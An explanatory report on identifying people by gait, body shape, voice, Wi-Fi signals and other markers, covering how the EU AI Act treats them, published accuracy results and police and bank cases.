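The AI Act mixes signal-based and use-based rules, often within a few lines of each other. It bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras. Lawmakers were responding to companies such as Clearview AI. The European Commission interprets much of the ban broadly. In its view, the ban applies if someone could use the database for face recognition, even if the database has other purposes, and a company cannot avoid it by collecting images of one group of people at a time until it has everyone.

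The 2025 guidelines say, however, that the ban does not apply to other biometric data "such as voice samples". A company could collect voices from podcasts and online videos, attach names to them and sell a service that identifies unknown callers without violating this ban. The Future of Privacy Forum points to another gap, as the ban does not seem to prevent police from using face databases scraped before it took effect.

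Privacy laws fill much of this gap. The GDPR covers voice templates as well as face templates, and regulators used it against scraping before the AI Act existed. The Italian and French authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it about €30 million in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the GDPR the most comprehensive protection in this area. Regulators would probably raise similar objections to a company that scraped voices to identify people, but they would have to argue from general principles about consent and lawful purpose, whereas the AI Act explicitly prohibits the same conduct with faces.

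The ban on live identification is closer to a use-based rule. It applies whether a system recognises faces, gaits or voices, but only if the system works in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. It has exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Police can use these exceptions only if their national law allows it. The ban does not cover a shop that scans its customers for its own purposes, or police who search footage after the people in it have gone home. The systems used in those cases are classed as high-risk instead.

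Changing the layout of a building can affect whether the ban applies as much as changing the signal can. The ban covers only *remote* identification, and the European Commission thinks that a face recognition camera at a stadium entrance, which looks for people on a blacklist, is not remote because visitors have to step in front of it. In the draft, the same applies to a terrorism watchlist check at the entrance to a fenced-off part of a city square, provided that people know about the check and must stand in a marked zone facing the scanner. If the same software and watchlist were used with a ceiling camera, the identification would be remote. The distinction makes some sense, because people at a marked gate at least know what is happening and can turn back. But someone who wants to attend a public event in the square has little choice, and the system still compares every visitor with a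 list of suspects.

The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission interprets it as covering only inferences from such data, to match the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems. On this reading, an employer may not use software that detects a call-centre worker's anger from her voice or typing rhythm, but this ban does not stop the employer from inferring the same anger from the words she types.

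The ban on sorting people by sensitive traits has similar limits. Under the 2025 guidelines, the ban covers software that claims to deduce someone's religion from a face or a tattoo. Sorting people by clothes or accessories, "such as scarfs or crosses", falls outside the definition of biometric categorisation, even though a cross on a necklace is probably better evidence of religion than the shape of a face.

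### What applies now

The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and most of the Act's other provisions since August 2026. The main rules for high-risk biometric systems were also due then, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation adopted this year, postponed them, partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that suppliers are meant to follow. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that the EU mainly gained time.

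The Omnibus also added prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, they cover intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child abuse material. They do not change what counts as identification.

For the next year, that question matters most for live police surveillance. If following an unnamed person by face or gait counts as remote biometric identification, the ban already covers it. Police who search recorded footage do not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, including authorisation. For now, the Law Enforcement Directive and national law limit these searches.

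## How well do gait and body shape identify people?

The accuracy of gait recognition affects whether European privacy law treats gait templates as biometric data, and how well gait could substitute for the face where a law bans only face recognition. Published results suggest that gait does not yet identify people nearly as reliably as a clear view of the face, although gait software has become good at the easier task of narrowing a list of several hundred people to twenty.

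### From a walk to a template

A gait system first has to find the walker in each video frame and keep track of who is who. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can go wrong in FarSight, a research system that combines face, gait and body shape. Its detector sometimes mistook traffic cones for people. In one recording of three people, a standard tracking program mixed them up after some had briefly blocked the camera's view of the others. A template computed from such a track would blend two people's walks. The team added a second detector to catch false detections and a step to correct mixed-up tracks.

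The software then usually discards most of the picture. One method cuts the figure out of its background, leaving a white silhouette on black with no face, colour or pattern. The silhouette keeps the outline of the body and of anything worn over it. Another method estimates where the hips, knees, ankles and other joints are, and links them into a moving skeleton. This removes most of the outline, but a long skirt hides the knees and makes their position harder to estimate.

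A neural network turns the series of silhouettes or skeletons into a template. It typically computes a set of numbers from each frame and combines the sets, for example by keeping the highest value each number reaches in any frame. The system then compares this template with stored ones, as in face recognition.

Combining frames in this way can lose their order. Some widely used networks ignore the order entirely and still recognise people well. Shuffled frames no longer show a person walking, so these networks must rely heavily on the shapes in them, such as the width of the shoulders or how far apart the feet get. Much of what researchers call gait recognition is therefore partly recognition of body shape.

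### Clothes, bags and camera angles

A long coat hides the legs, and a rucksack changes the wearer's outline and posture. Seen from the front, a walker's legs barely seem to swing. High heels, a sprained ankle or ten years of ageing can change the walk itself. Darkness is a particular problem for methods based on silhouettes, because the software can't separate the figure cleanly from the background. *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that these methods reached at most 27.3 per cent accuracy in low light.

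Clothing also makes test results harder to interpret. If the people in a dataset wear the same clothes in every recording, a network can score well by learning the shape of their clothes. *BarbieGait* (2026) tries to prevent this with computer-generated walkers who each appear in many outfits, so that the network has to learn what stays the same when the clothes change. According to the paper, clothing varies little in Gait3D and GREW, two of the main datasets meant to represent real conditions. Software may score well on those datasets partly because the people in them haven't changed their clothes.

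### Results in the laboratory and outside it

CASIA-B, a laboratory dataset, has recordings of 124 people from 11 angles, walking normally, carrying a bag or wearing a coat. According to *Beyond Motion Pattern* (2025), researchers commonly train their software on 74 of these people and test it on the other 50. *Watch Where You Move* (2025) reports an average rank-1 accuracy of 95.5 per cent across the three conditions, meaning the software ranked the right person first in about 19 of every 20 searches. But each search covered only 50 people, and the conditions did not include unusual shoes, an injury or a gap of years between recordings.

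Other datasets use footage closer to what police would have. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) describes Gait3D, filmed by 39 cameras in a supermarket, with 1,000 people set aside for testing, and GREW, which covers 26,345 people filmed by 882 cameras. A smaller set, CCPG, has 200 people and focuses on changes of clothing. The table gives some of the best recent results on each, and its ranges also include scores from *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026).

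| Dataset | Setting | People | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B | Laboratory, with bags and coats | 124 (50 in the test) | 95.5% |
| CCPG | Planned changes of clothing | 200 | 84.8% |
| Gait3D | Supermarket cameras | About 4,000 (1,000 in the test) | 76.5–78.3% |
| GREW | Hundreds of cameras in uncontrolled conditions | 26,345 (only some in the test) | 80.2–81.2% |

Outside the laboratory, good gait software picks the wrong person in about one search in five, even when the right person is guaranteed to be in the database. The Gait3D and GREW ranges come from three methods published between November 2025 and April 2026, and the oldest has the highest score on both sets. *DPAGait* (2026), published in November, still tests its method on Gait3D, GREW and CCPG, so these datasets remain useful tests.

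CCPG contains far fewer people whom the software could mistake for the right one, so its score may not mean that a change of clothes matters less than a supermarket setting. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports only 64.8 per cent for walkers in changed clothing, and presents this as a remarkable result. The position of the camera matters too. *Learning Geometric Invariance* describes software designed to tolerate changes in the scale and rotation of the figure, which raised average accuracy on CCPG by 6.1 percentage points. The CCGR-Mini dataset tests a wider range of disturbances, with 970 people and 53 conditions.

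The Gait3D test also resembles re-identification more than a search for a named suspect. The software recognises a shopper from one camera to another, probably in the same clothes. That would help an investigator follow someone through a building, but it is weaker evidence that police could recognise the same person months later in different clothes. Police also generally lack a database of named people's walks to search.

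### Why these scores don't compare directly with face searches

The best face recognition software makes far fewer errors on far longer lists. In 2023 it was 99.9 per cent accurate when searching 12 million mugshots, and it has probably improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's latest search of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry, but the announcement gives no error rates.

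Face recognition is less accurate with poorer photographs than with those behind these figures. NIST (2020) attributes its low error rates mostly to excellent pictures of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. The supermarket's customers, by contrast, were not posing for a gait camera. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a summary of the 2023 tests by the software company Neurotechnology, reports that the best algorithm failed to put the right person first for 5.17 per cent of profile views in a search of 1.6 million people. It failed on 3.87 per cent of pictures from immigration kiosks, where the camera sits above a touchscreen and often catches people looking down. NIST (2019) also found that at least 5 per cent of images gave such weak scores that a human had to separate true matches from false ones, even though the software often ranked the right person first.

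The short lists in gait tests flatter gait recognition, though it's hard to say by how much. Suppose that software finds the right person 80 per cent of the time in a list of 1,000. If every stranger on the list has the same small chance of outscoring the right person, lengthening the list to 10,000 is like making the software pass the original test ten times in a row. Accuracy would fall to

0.8^10, or about 11 per cent,

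and with a million people it would be practically zero. On the opposite assumption, 80 per cent of the recordings are clear enough to beat any number of strangers and the rest are hopeless. The length of the list would then make no difference.

Face recognition with good photographs behaves more like the second case. When NIST's list grew from 1.6 million to 12 million mugshots, the lowest failure rate rose only from 0.08 to 0.10 per cent, whereas under the first assumption it would have risen to about 0.6 per cent. This doesn't show that gait would hold up equally well, because a way of walking may have many more near-duplicates than a clearly photographed face. The gait datasets described above can't settle the matter because they each include far fewer than a million people.

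### Recognising people from a kilometre away

The BRIAR programme (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range) allows a fairer comparison of gait and face recognition because both can be tested on the same recordings. It belongs to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes BRIAR's aim as recognising people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from watchtowers and drones. Some of the recordings come from as far as 1,000 metres away.

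Liu and colleagues tested FarSight on 424 people. The reference database had good photographs and indoor video of them from several angles, and the test videos showed them outdoors, from long distances or from above. Each search covered about 880 people, roughly 670 of whom served only as extra candidates. The face was hidden, too small or otherwise unusable in some videos, and visible, though often in poor quality, in the rest.

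In the table, "In top 20" is the share of searches in which the right person was among the 20 closest matches. "Missed" is the share of people on the list whom the system failed to find when its threshold was set to give false alerts for 1 per cent of people not on the list.

| Signal | In top 20, face unusable | Missed, face unusable | In top 20, face visible | Missed, face visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
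| Face | 42.9% | 82.5% | 80.0% | 57.1% |
| Gait | 90.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% | 75.9% |
| Body shape | 79.1% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| All three combined | 91.0% | 69.3% | 95.5% | 44.9% |

When the face was unusable, gait recognition ranked the right person in the top 20 more than twice as often as face recognition did. Choosing 20 people at random would have included the right person about 2 per cent of the time. Adding the face and body shape to gait barely improved the result. The software would be useful to a detective with distant footage of a masked man and a list of 880 possible suspects.

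The same software would be poor at raising alerts when listed people appear. Gait found only about 22 of every 100 listed people when false alerts were kept down to 1 per cent, a rate well above the recommended limit for police face recognition. This is because the software can rank someone near the top without scoring them much higher than the strangers around them, so a threshold high enough to exclude most strangers also excludes most of the listed people. When faces were visible, face recognition did worse than gait on the top-20 measure but found 43 of every 100 listed people, and all three signals together found 55.

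Distance also makes face recognition less accurate. In a NIST test of face recognition in BRIAR video, FarSight missed 32 per cent of listed people at the same rate of false alerts, while two commercial systems missed 53 and 66 per cent. Mugshot results are poor evidence of how well face recognition works from a drone, much as CASIA-B results are poor evidence of how well gait software works on a street.

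Body shape alone put the right person in the top 20 in 79.1 per cent of searches, which again suggests that movement is only part of what a gait system uses. It is even harder to tell what FarSight's gait component measures, because it replaces some of the usual gait-specific processing with a large, general-purpose vision model. But BRIAR's recordings include changes of clothing, so the software can't have relied on outfits alone.

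Gait recognition is also improving quickly. The previous version of FarSight, from 2024, put the right person in the top 20 in only 48.6 per cent of gait searches when the face was unusable. A seller who argues today that gait templates are too unreliable to count as biometric data under European law might have a much weaker argument in a few years.

### Police use in China and India

Watrix, a Beijing company founded by a Tsinghua University computer scientist and some students, was an early seller of gait recognition. A writer for City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, visited the company around the start of the coronavirus pandemic. One student suggested that the software could adjust a smart home's temperature to suit whoever walked in, but conceded that its real uses were in law enforcement and security. The team argued that gait recognition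 was less intrusive than face recognition and expected it to survive even if many countries banned face recognition. Watrix was also exploring floor sensors, which people are much less likely to notice than cameras.

The writer tried to fool the software by walking in contorted ways, but it recognised him every time. He described gait as unique and impossible to falsify, but the demonstration doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It took place in one small room, he presumably wore the same clothes throughout, and the article doesn't give the number of people in the database. Software that had learned his build or the outline of his jacket, rather than his gait, could have passed the same test. The company's computer scientist said there was no way to know how the software identified anyone. There appears to have been no independent accuracy test of Watrix's software since then, so its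 early claims are mainly of historical interest.

In a more recent case, on 16 October 2026, a man attacked an 82-year-old woman in her home in Nagpur, central India, and fled. The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026) reports that police examined footage from more than 80 cameras and arrested a suspect within days. It credits "gait analysis, aided by AI tools and technical data". Police said the suspect often changed his clothes or disguised himself to avoid recognition, which would have made searching by clothing less useful.

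The Hitavada doesn't name any software, database or error rate. Officers may have run a gait recognition program on the footage, or they may have noticed a distinctive walk themselves and used AI only to sort through the video. "Technical data" could include phone records, which may have led police to the suspect instead of his walk. Police say they have linked him to five other cases, but the newspaper reports an arrest, not a conviction. Police were willing to credit gait analysis in public, but the case provides almost no evidence of its accuracy.

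### A false accusation in Washington

On 5 January 2021, the night before the attack on the US Capitol, someone left pipe bombs near the headquarters of the Democratic and Republican national committees. In November 2025, the conservative news site the Blaze accused a former Capitol Police officer of planting them. Mediaite's *Thomas Massie Accuses FBI of Arresting Wrong Man* says the Blaze's report relied heavily on a gait analysis, which supposedly found her walk 94 to 98 per cent consistent with the suspect's. The report also drew on unnamed sources and an online investigator. Outsiders could not easily check the comparison because the Blaze used footage that it said the FBI had not released, according to Straight Arrow News' *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case*.

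The 98 per cent figure is a similarity score, not a probability, and it means little unless we know how many other people would have seemed equally similar. Even if the method wrongly matched only 2 per cent of people, a generous assumption, it would match 10,000 out of 500,000 adults in and around a large city. A gait match could reasonably have added a little weight to strong independent evidence. Straight Arrow News notes that the American Bar Association has cautioned against using gait analysis as the only way to identify a suspect.

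The accusation led to an FBI investigation of the woman and affected her job before anyone disproved it, according to Washington Examiner's *Ex-Capitol Police officer sues Blaze* (2026). Her lawsuit, as described in The Bulwark's *Lawsuit*, alleges that the FBI sent agents in tactical gear, bomb-sniffing dogs and a helicopter to her home. A law that restricted only police use of gait software would not have prevented the original comparison, because a news outlet published it. Such a law might not have stopped the FBI from acting on the result either, unless it also covered matches that police receive from others without requesting them. San Francisco's ban on face recognition exempts such matches.

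On 4 December 2025, the FBI announced that its suspect was a man. Law&Crime reports that he allegedly confessed, and that the Blaze fired its reporter and retracted the story. The woman sued the site's owner in April 2026. The man's trial is due to begin in February 2027, according to ABC News' *Trial for alleged Jan. 6 pipe bomber set for February* (2026).

Raw Story's *MAGA official suffers humiliation as DOJ obliterates high-profile pipe bomb case* (2026) reports that in August, after the retraction, the defendant was still trying to blame the bombs on the former officer, whom investigators had cleared, and that federal prosecutors urged the judge to reject the attempt.

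## How well do voice, radio signals, heartbeats and other markers identify people?

Among the alternatives to face recognition, voice has been in ordinary use the longest. Banks use it to check customers' identities, prisons use it to monitor telephone calls, and NIST has tested the software since 1996. The other markers have been used and tested much less, although a recent experiment identified people with 99.5 per cent accuracy from the way their bodies disturbed Wi-Fi signals as they walked. High accuracy alone isn't enough to replace face recognition on a street, because an operator also has to capture the signal from strangers who aren't cooperating and needs stored samples from the people sought.

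### How a voice becomes a template

A speaker recognition system tries to identify who is talking, regardless of what they say. It removes the silences, cuts the remaining sound into very short slices and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24* (Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues) describes software from Johns Hopkins University and MIT that takes up to 80 such measurements per slice. A neural network then combines the slices into a template of 192 numbers, giving more weight to the informative ones.

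The Johns Hopkins and MIT team had 836,000 recordings of 14,903 people to train its network, and mostly used pieces a few seconds long. The team added background noise and echoes, and put some recordings through a simulated telephone line, so that the network would learn to ignore these effects.

A traditional telephone line removes the part of the voice above about 4,000 hertz, and compression distorts the rest. Most research uses clearer sound from online videos, according to *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025). Many published results therefore come from easier material than an investigator's recording of a call.

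### Results in NIST's tests

Speaker tests usually report an equal error rate, which is the error rate when the threshold is set so that the software misses the right speaker as often as it wrongly matches two different people. Barahona and colleagues list one network with an equal error rate of 0.76 per cent on VoxCeleb1, a standard set of clips from online videos. After extra training on phone calls, the same kind of network had a rate of 8.06 per cent on NIST's 2024 evaluation, more than ten times as high.

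NIST's recordings came from phone calls and videos, in Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. The unknown clips lasted from about 5 to 60 seconds. Eleven teams took part, according to Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues' *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2025). Villalba and colleagues reduced their error rate to 3.60 per cent by combining five systems. Their error rate was 5.96 per cent in the part of the contest that allowed only NIST's training data, so much of the improvement probably came from training on more people's voices.

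A rate of 3.6 per cent may be tolerable when a bank has other ways to check a caller. It would be hopeless for searching a long list. By the watchlist formula given earlier, someone who is not on a list of only 100 people would have a

1 − (1 − 0.036)^100, or about 97 per cent,

chance of matching at least one person on it. An investigator could raise the threshold, but would then miss more of the people sought. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of police cameras, by comparison, face recognition found 89 per cent of listed people with roughly one false match in a hundred million comparisons.

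That comparison is a little unfair to voice because the recordings differ so much. NIST's evaluation also included a test with both sound and pictures, which allows a closer comparison. In that test, Villalba and colleagues had an equal error rate of 4.18 per cent with voices, 2.07 per cent with faces and 0.83 per cent with the two combined. If a law banned the face part of such a system, the operator could still use the voice part, but the error rate would be about five times as high.

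### Noise, short clips and different languages

Voices are harder to match when the two recordings come from different kinds of equipment. For an improved version of the Johns Hopkins and MIT system, the equal error rate was 2.98 per cent when both samples came from phone calls or both from videos, and 3.77 per cent when one came from each. On NIST's main measure, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, the mismatch made results 46 per cent worse. This is a problem for police, who may well need to compare a threatening phone call with a suspect's online video.

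A change of language made results only 5 to 12 per cent worse on the same measure. Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues (2026), however, write in *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* that a change of language makes speaker verification significantly less accurate, and that the field's reliance on English recordings makes this worse. The two findings may be compatible, because Villalba and colleagues had adapted their software to the three languages in NIST's test. Police with a recording in another language might not have software adapted to it.

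Short stored recordings of known speakers were less of a problem than NIST expected. Greenberg and colleagues report that some systems did better with three 10-second samples of a known speaker than with three 60-second ones. This doesn't mean that a few seconds of an *unknown* voice are enough. The MIT half of Villalba's team thought recordings with under 15 seconds of speech were different enough to score separately. Barahona and colleagues reduced their error rate from 8.51 to 6.47 per cent by using 40-second clips instead of 6-second ones in the last stage of training.

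A bad phone line can make a voice check reject a genuine customer. A man who failed the check at first direct, HSBC's British telephone and online bank, complained that the system struggled with regional accents. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5929733*, a decision from around the start of 2026, the ombudsman found no evidence of this and thought poor reception might have been responsible. She relied partly on an explanation from the bank that she could not share, so outsiders can't judge how well the system handles accents.

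### Cloned voices

The ombudsman also reasoned, wrongly by then, that a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". In early 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox uploaded five minutes of his own speech to a free voice-generating service and used the synthetic voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank, where he could see his balance and recent transactions. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that he first had to make some adjustments, such as having the software read a longer text so that it sounded more natural.

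One successful attempt doesn't show how often such attacks work, and both cloning software and banks' defences have changed since then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" the voiceprint as a security check, according to Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025). Not all banks have drawn the same conclusion. In October 2026, banks were still explaining their countermeasures against cloned voices to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore for its article *Voice cloning e banche* (2026).

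Voice cloning can let a criminal pass as a bank's customer, and it can also mislead police who are trying to identify an unknown caller. If the caller used a clone of someone else's voice, even a perfectly accurate match would lead police to the wrong person. A caller who only wants to stay anonymous could use a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody.

### Banks, tax offices and prisons

Most bank voice systems need the customer's cooperation. Lloyds Bank customers phone to set up the service, prove their identity in the usual way and agree to have their voice recorded, and the bank makes a voiceprint from the recording. HSBC UK (2021) reported more than 2.8 million active users of its equivalent system and credited it with preventing £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. That is the bank's own figure, from before voice cloning became easy. Australia's tax office also checks callers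 by voice and, when it enrols them, links each voiceprint to a tax or business number and a date of birth, according to the ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026).

Prisons use voice recognition on people who may not want to be identified. American prisoners typically enter a PIN to make a call, and some use another prisoner's PIN to hide whom they are phoning. An official at a Florida jail told The Intercept (2019) that this was why his county had bought voice recognition from Securus, a prison telephone company. He said that Securus would keep the voiceprints permanently. The software could also identify people outside prison, so friends and relatives who talk to prisoners may end up in a reference database without having been accused of anything.

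LEO Technologies, a Texas company, launched Verus Voice AI this year and offers to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified", according to The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call*. The software continuously builds and updates voice identities without waiting for staff to run a search, although the company says qualified people review every finding. Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior* reports that the company launched it alongside a product that analyses prison camera footage for movements and relationships.

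Prisons suit voice recognition unusually well. They already record calls, and the software can first compare the caller's voice with that of the prisoner whose PIN was used. If the voices don't match, the caller is probably another prisoner, so the software has only a limited, known group to search. Success in a prison would not show that the same software could pick out a stranger's voice from a whole city's calls.

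Since 2017, Germany's asylum office has used technology that estimates which dialect an applicant speaks. Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that people also call it "speech biometrics", although it does not recognise the applicant. This is categorisation by trait, and its errors can harm someone without misidentifying them.

BFEG, a British Home Office advisory group on the ethics of biometrics and forensics, took evidence on voice recognition from the tax authority, the Metropolitan Police and others. The group warned that use was rising while oversight was falling behind, and recommended new regulatory bodies, according to Biometric Update's *UK's biometric advisory group recommends voice recognition regulator*. At the time, British debate about regulation focused more on face recognition.

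### Recognising a walk by Wi-Fi

A Wi-Fi signal bounces off walls, furniture and people on its way from a router to a laptop. Someone who walks through the room changes those reflections, and a neural network can learn to tell people apart by the pattern of changes. The method requires no camera, and the person does not have to carry a phone.

Wi-Fi equipment already takes these measurements because it needs them to work well. Newer routers aim their signal at each device, a technique called beamforming. To help the router aim, the device regularly sends back a compressed report of how the signal arrived. These reports are unencrypted, so anybody within range can record them with an ordinary Wi-Fi card, without the network's password.

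In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) tested whether the reports could identify people. They recorded 197 volunteers walking through a room at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and got usable beamforming data for 161 of them, with about 40 normal walks each. They trained a fairly simple neural network on 80 per cent of these walks and tested it on the rest. It identified the right person 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.6 per cent for random guessing.

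The network still recognised people reliably when they carried a backpack or a crate of bottles, and did somewhat worse when they hurried or went through a turnstile. Accuracy fell only slightly when the receiving antenna was in the next room. Most earlier Wi-Fi experiments had included fewer than 50 people, and some only five or six.

The team also tried the fuller signal measurements that earlier studies had used, which require modified equipment. To their surprise, the same approach reached only 82.4 per cent with these measurements. They suggest that the compression in beamforming reports may remove noise, but they don't know exactly how a person's gait affects the reports.

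The team tested whether the network was simply recognising the state of the room at the time of each visit by giving it recordings of the empty room made just before and after the visits. Its top two guesses included a participant from an adjacent visit only 2.34 per cent of the time, so it was not relying on the room alone.

That check can't rule out clothing. Each person took part for up to an hour, and the training and test walks seem to come from the same visit, presumably in the same clothes and shoes. The volunteers came from a student panel and averaged 23 years old, and the team had told them not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. This may have made their movements easier to measure, but it also made them look more alike, which should have made the task harder. Todt and colleagues list long-term reliability among the open questions.

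A bigger limitation is that the network could only identify someone as one of the 161 people it was trained on, never as a stranger. Nearly everyone on a street would be a stranger, and the experiment gives no false match rate for strangers.

The system also depended heavily on the position of the antenna. When the team trained the network with one antenna and tested it with the others, accuracy fell below 5 per cent, though it could exceed 25 per cent between two antennas at the same spot but different heights. With this method, police therefore couldn't collect people's Wi-Fi patterns at a station and use them to find the same people in a shopping centre. Crowds are a further problem because every moving body disturbs the signal.

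The more realistic danger is a network that covers the same place every day. Todt and colleagues imagine a café on the way to a protest. On ordinary days, its Wi-Fi could link a woman's walk to the phone in her pocket. If she left the phone at home on the day of the protest, as civil rights groups often advise, the network could still recognise her walk. The experiment did not test recognition across days, but the scenario avoids the antenna problem, and the network would add people to its database automatically as they walked past.

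A ban on face recognition would not affect such a system, and Wi-Fi patterns are not on the Illinois list of biometric identifiers. The Karlsruhe team, however, told volunteers in an information sheet that the study would record biometric data of the kind that Article 9 of the GDPR protects.

Some developers want to use Wi-Fi measurements to authenticate people, but attackers could fake these measurements, much as they can clone a voice. *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (2026) describes how an attacker could use unencrypted beamforming feedback reports to reconstruct the fuller measurements that such a system checks, and then imitate a legitimate user or device.

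### Heartbeats, headsets and keyboards

The Pentagon's heartbeat laser detects the slight movements that a heartbeat causes at the surface of the body. The beam has to stay on one person long enough to measure the heartbeat, which is difficult if that person is walking through a crowd. The operator also needs an earlier recording of that person's heartbeat, and governments don't keep heartbeat recordings on file the way they keep passport photographs.

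Virtual-reality headsets continuously track the wearer's head and hands to draw the scene from the right angle. The company that runs the service therefore receives movement data, usually from people who have logged in, and could in principle compare it with the movements of an anonymous user. Websites could similarly compare typing rhythms, because they can time how long a visitor holds each key and how quickly the next one follows. A different game or keyboard may change the pattern.

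Todt and colleagues list an earlier experiment that identified people with 94.7 per cent accuracy from the way their typing disturbed a Wi-Fi signal, but it involved only 16 people.

Headset movements and typing patterns could reveal that an anonymous online account belongs to a known customer, but they are no use for identifying pedestrians, who give the operator no headset or typing data.

### From an experiment to a street

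Face recognition is easier to use on the street than other markers, regardless of template quality, because governments in many countries already hold named photographs of most adults, and ordinary cameras can photograph people as they walk past. For the other markers, an operator usually has to build the reference database first.

Voice comes closest, since banks, prisons and phone companies handle recordings of named people, and many other people post videos of themselves. But pedestrians are often silent, and a street microphone would pick up traffic and several conversations at once. NIST's 2024 evaluation included clips with more than one speaker, but when Villalba and colleagues looked at the videos, most seemed to have only one or two speakers, with the person of interest doing most of the talking.

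The alternatives to face recognition work best where an operator controls the setting and sees the same people repeatedly. A prison knows who is inside, a bank knows whose account a caller wants, and an office network covers the same staff every morning. A ban on face recognition there could leave a workable substitute. On an open street, none of these markers can yet replace a camera with a watchlist. The table omits headset movement and typing because a passer-by doesn't produce them.

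| Marker | Working distance | Cooperation | Prior enrolment | Stability over time | Evidence outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Across a street, or much further with more errors | None | Existing official photographs often suffice | Usually good for years | Police use, and tests with measured error rates |
| Gait and body shape | Similar to the face, and less dependent on a clear view of it | None, but the person must walk | Needed, and databases of named walks are rare | Clothing, injury and ageing can change it | Reported police use, with little evidence of accuracy |
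| Voice | Any distance by phone, short range by microphone | None, but the person must speak | Needed, though existing recordings may suffice | Illness and ageing can change it | Wide use by banks and prisons, mostly described by banks and vendors |
| Wi-Fi disturbance | Within range of the network, including the next room | None, but the person must walk through the signal | Needed, probably with the same antenna position | Untested beyond one visit in the Karlsruhe study | None from the Karlsruhe study |
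| Heartbeat by laser | At a distance, with a clear line to the body | None in principle, but the beam must stay on the person | Needed | Exertion and stress change the heart rate | A Pentagon project reported in 2019 |

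## How can a person be followed without biometric data?

A stranger's clothes, car or phone may be enough for an operator who only wants to know where the stranger went. The operator doesn't need a watchlist or a stored sample, and most of the definitions discussed above don't count clothes, cars or phones as biometric data.

### Searching video by description

An attribute search can use a neural network to label every figure in the video from a fixed list, with labels such as "red jacket", "long hair" or "rucksack". The system stores the labels with the time and the camera, and an officer can then filter the results much as a shopper filters products on a website. The officer can't search for anything the developers left off the list.

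Newer systems avoid this limit by using networks trained on captioned pictures. These networks turn images and text into lists of numbers that the software can compare, so the officer can type almost any phrase and get the closest pictures. Park, Park and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval*. It searches for rare attributes, such as holding a weapon or lying on the ground, because these narrow a search far more than gender or clothing colour.

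American police already search camera footage for people by description. Flock Safety, best known for its number-plate cameras, has a search feature called FreeForm that accepts ordinary phrases. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that police have used Flock cameras to look for people at least hundreds of times, with searches such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches included race or signs of political affiliation, and some covered many hundreds of cameras at once. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* describes FreeForm as a feature of Flock's Condor cameras, which can zoom in on people automatically.

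BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* reports that Flock Safety advertises searches for people, such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". This is hard to reconcile with the company's *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?* (2026), which describes the cameras as "not designed to search for people, scan faces, or track individuals", though that description may be true of the plate cameras alone.

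### Matching whole bodies between cameras

Re-identification starts from a picture instead of a description, and the software compares templates of whole figures between cameras. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) distinguishes short-term matching, when people are still wearing the same clothes, from long-term matching, which is much harder. Short-term matching is enough to follow someone through an airport.

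Vendors sometimes describe person-tracking products as non-biometric. Veritone says its Track product uses no biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale*. If a product compares whole-body templates, such a claim is hard to check, because developers don't tell the neural network whether to measure clothing or body shape. It learns to use whatever helps it match people.

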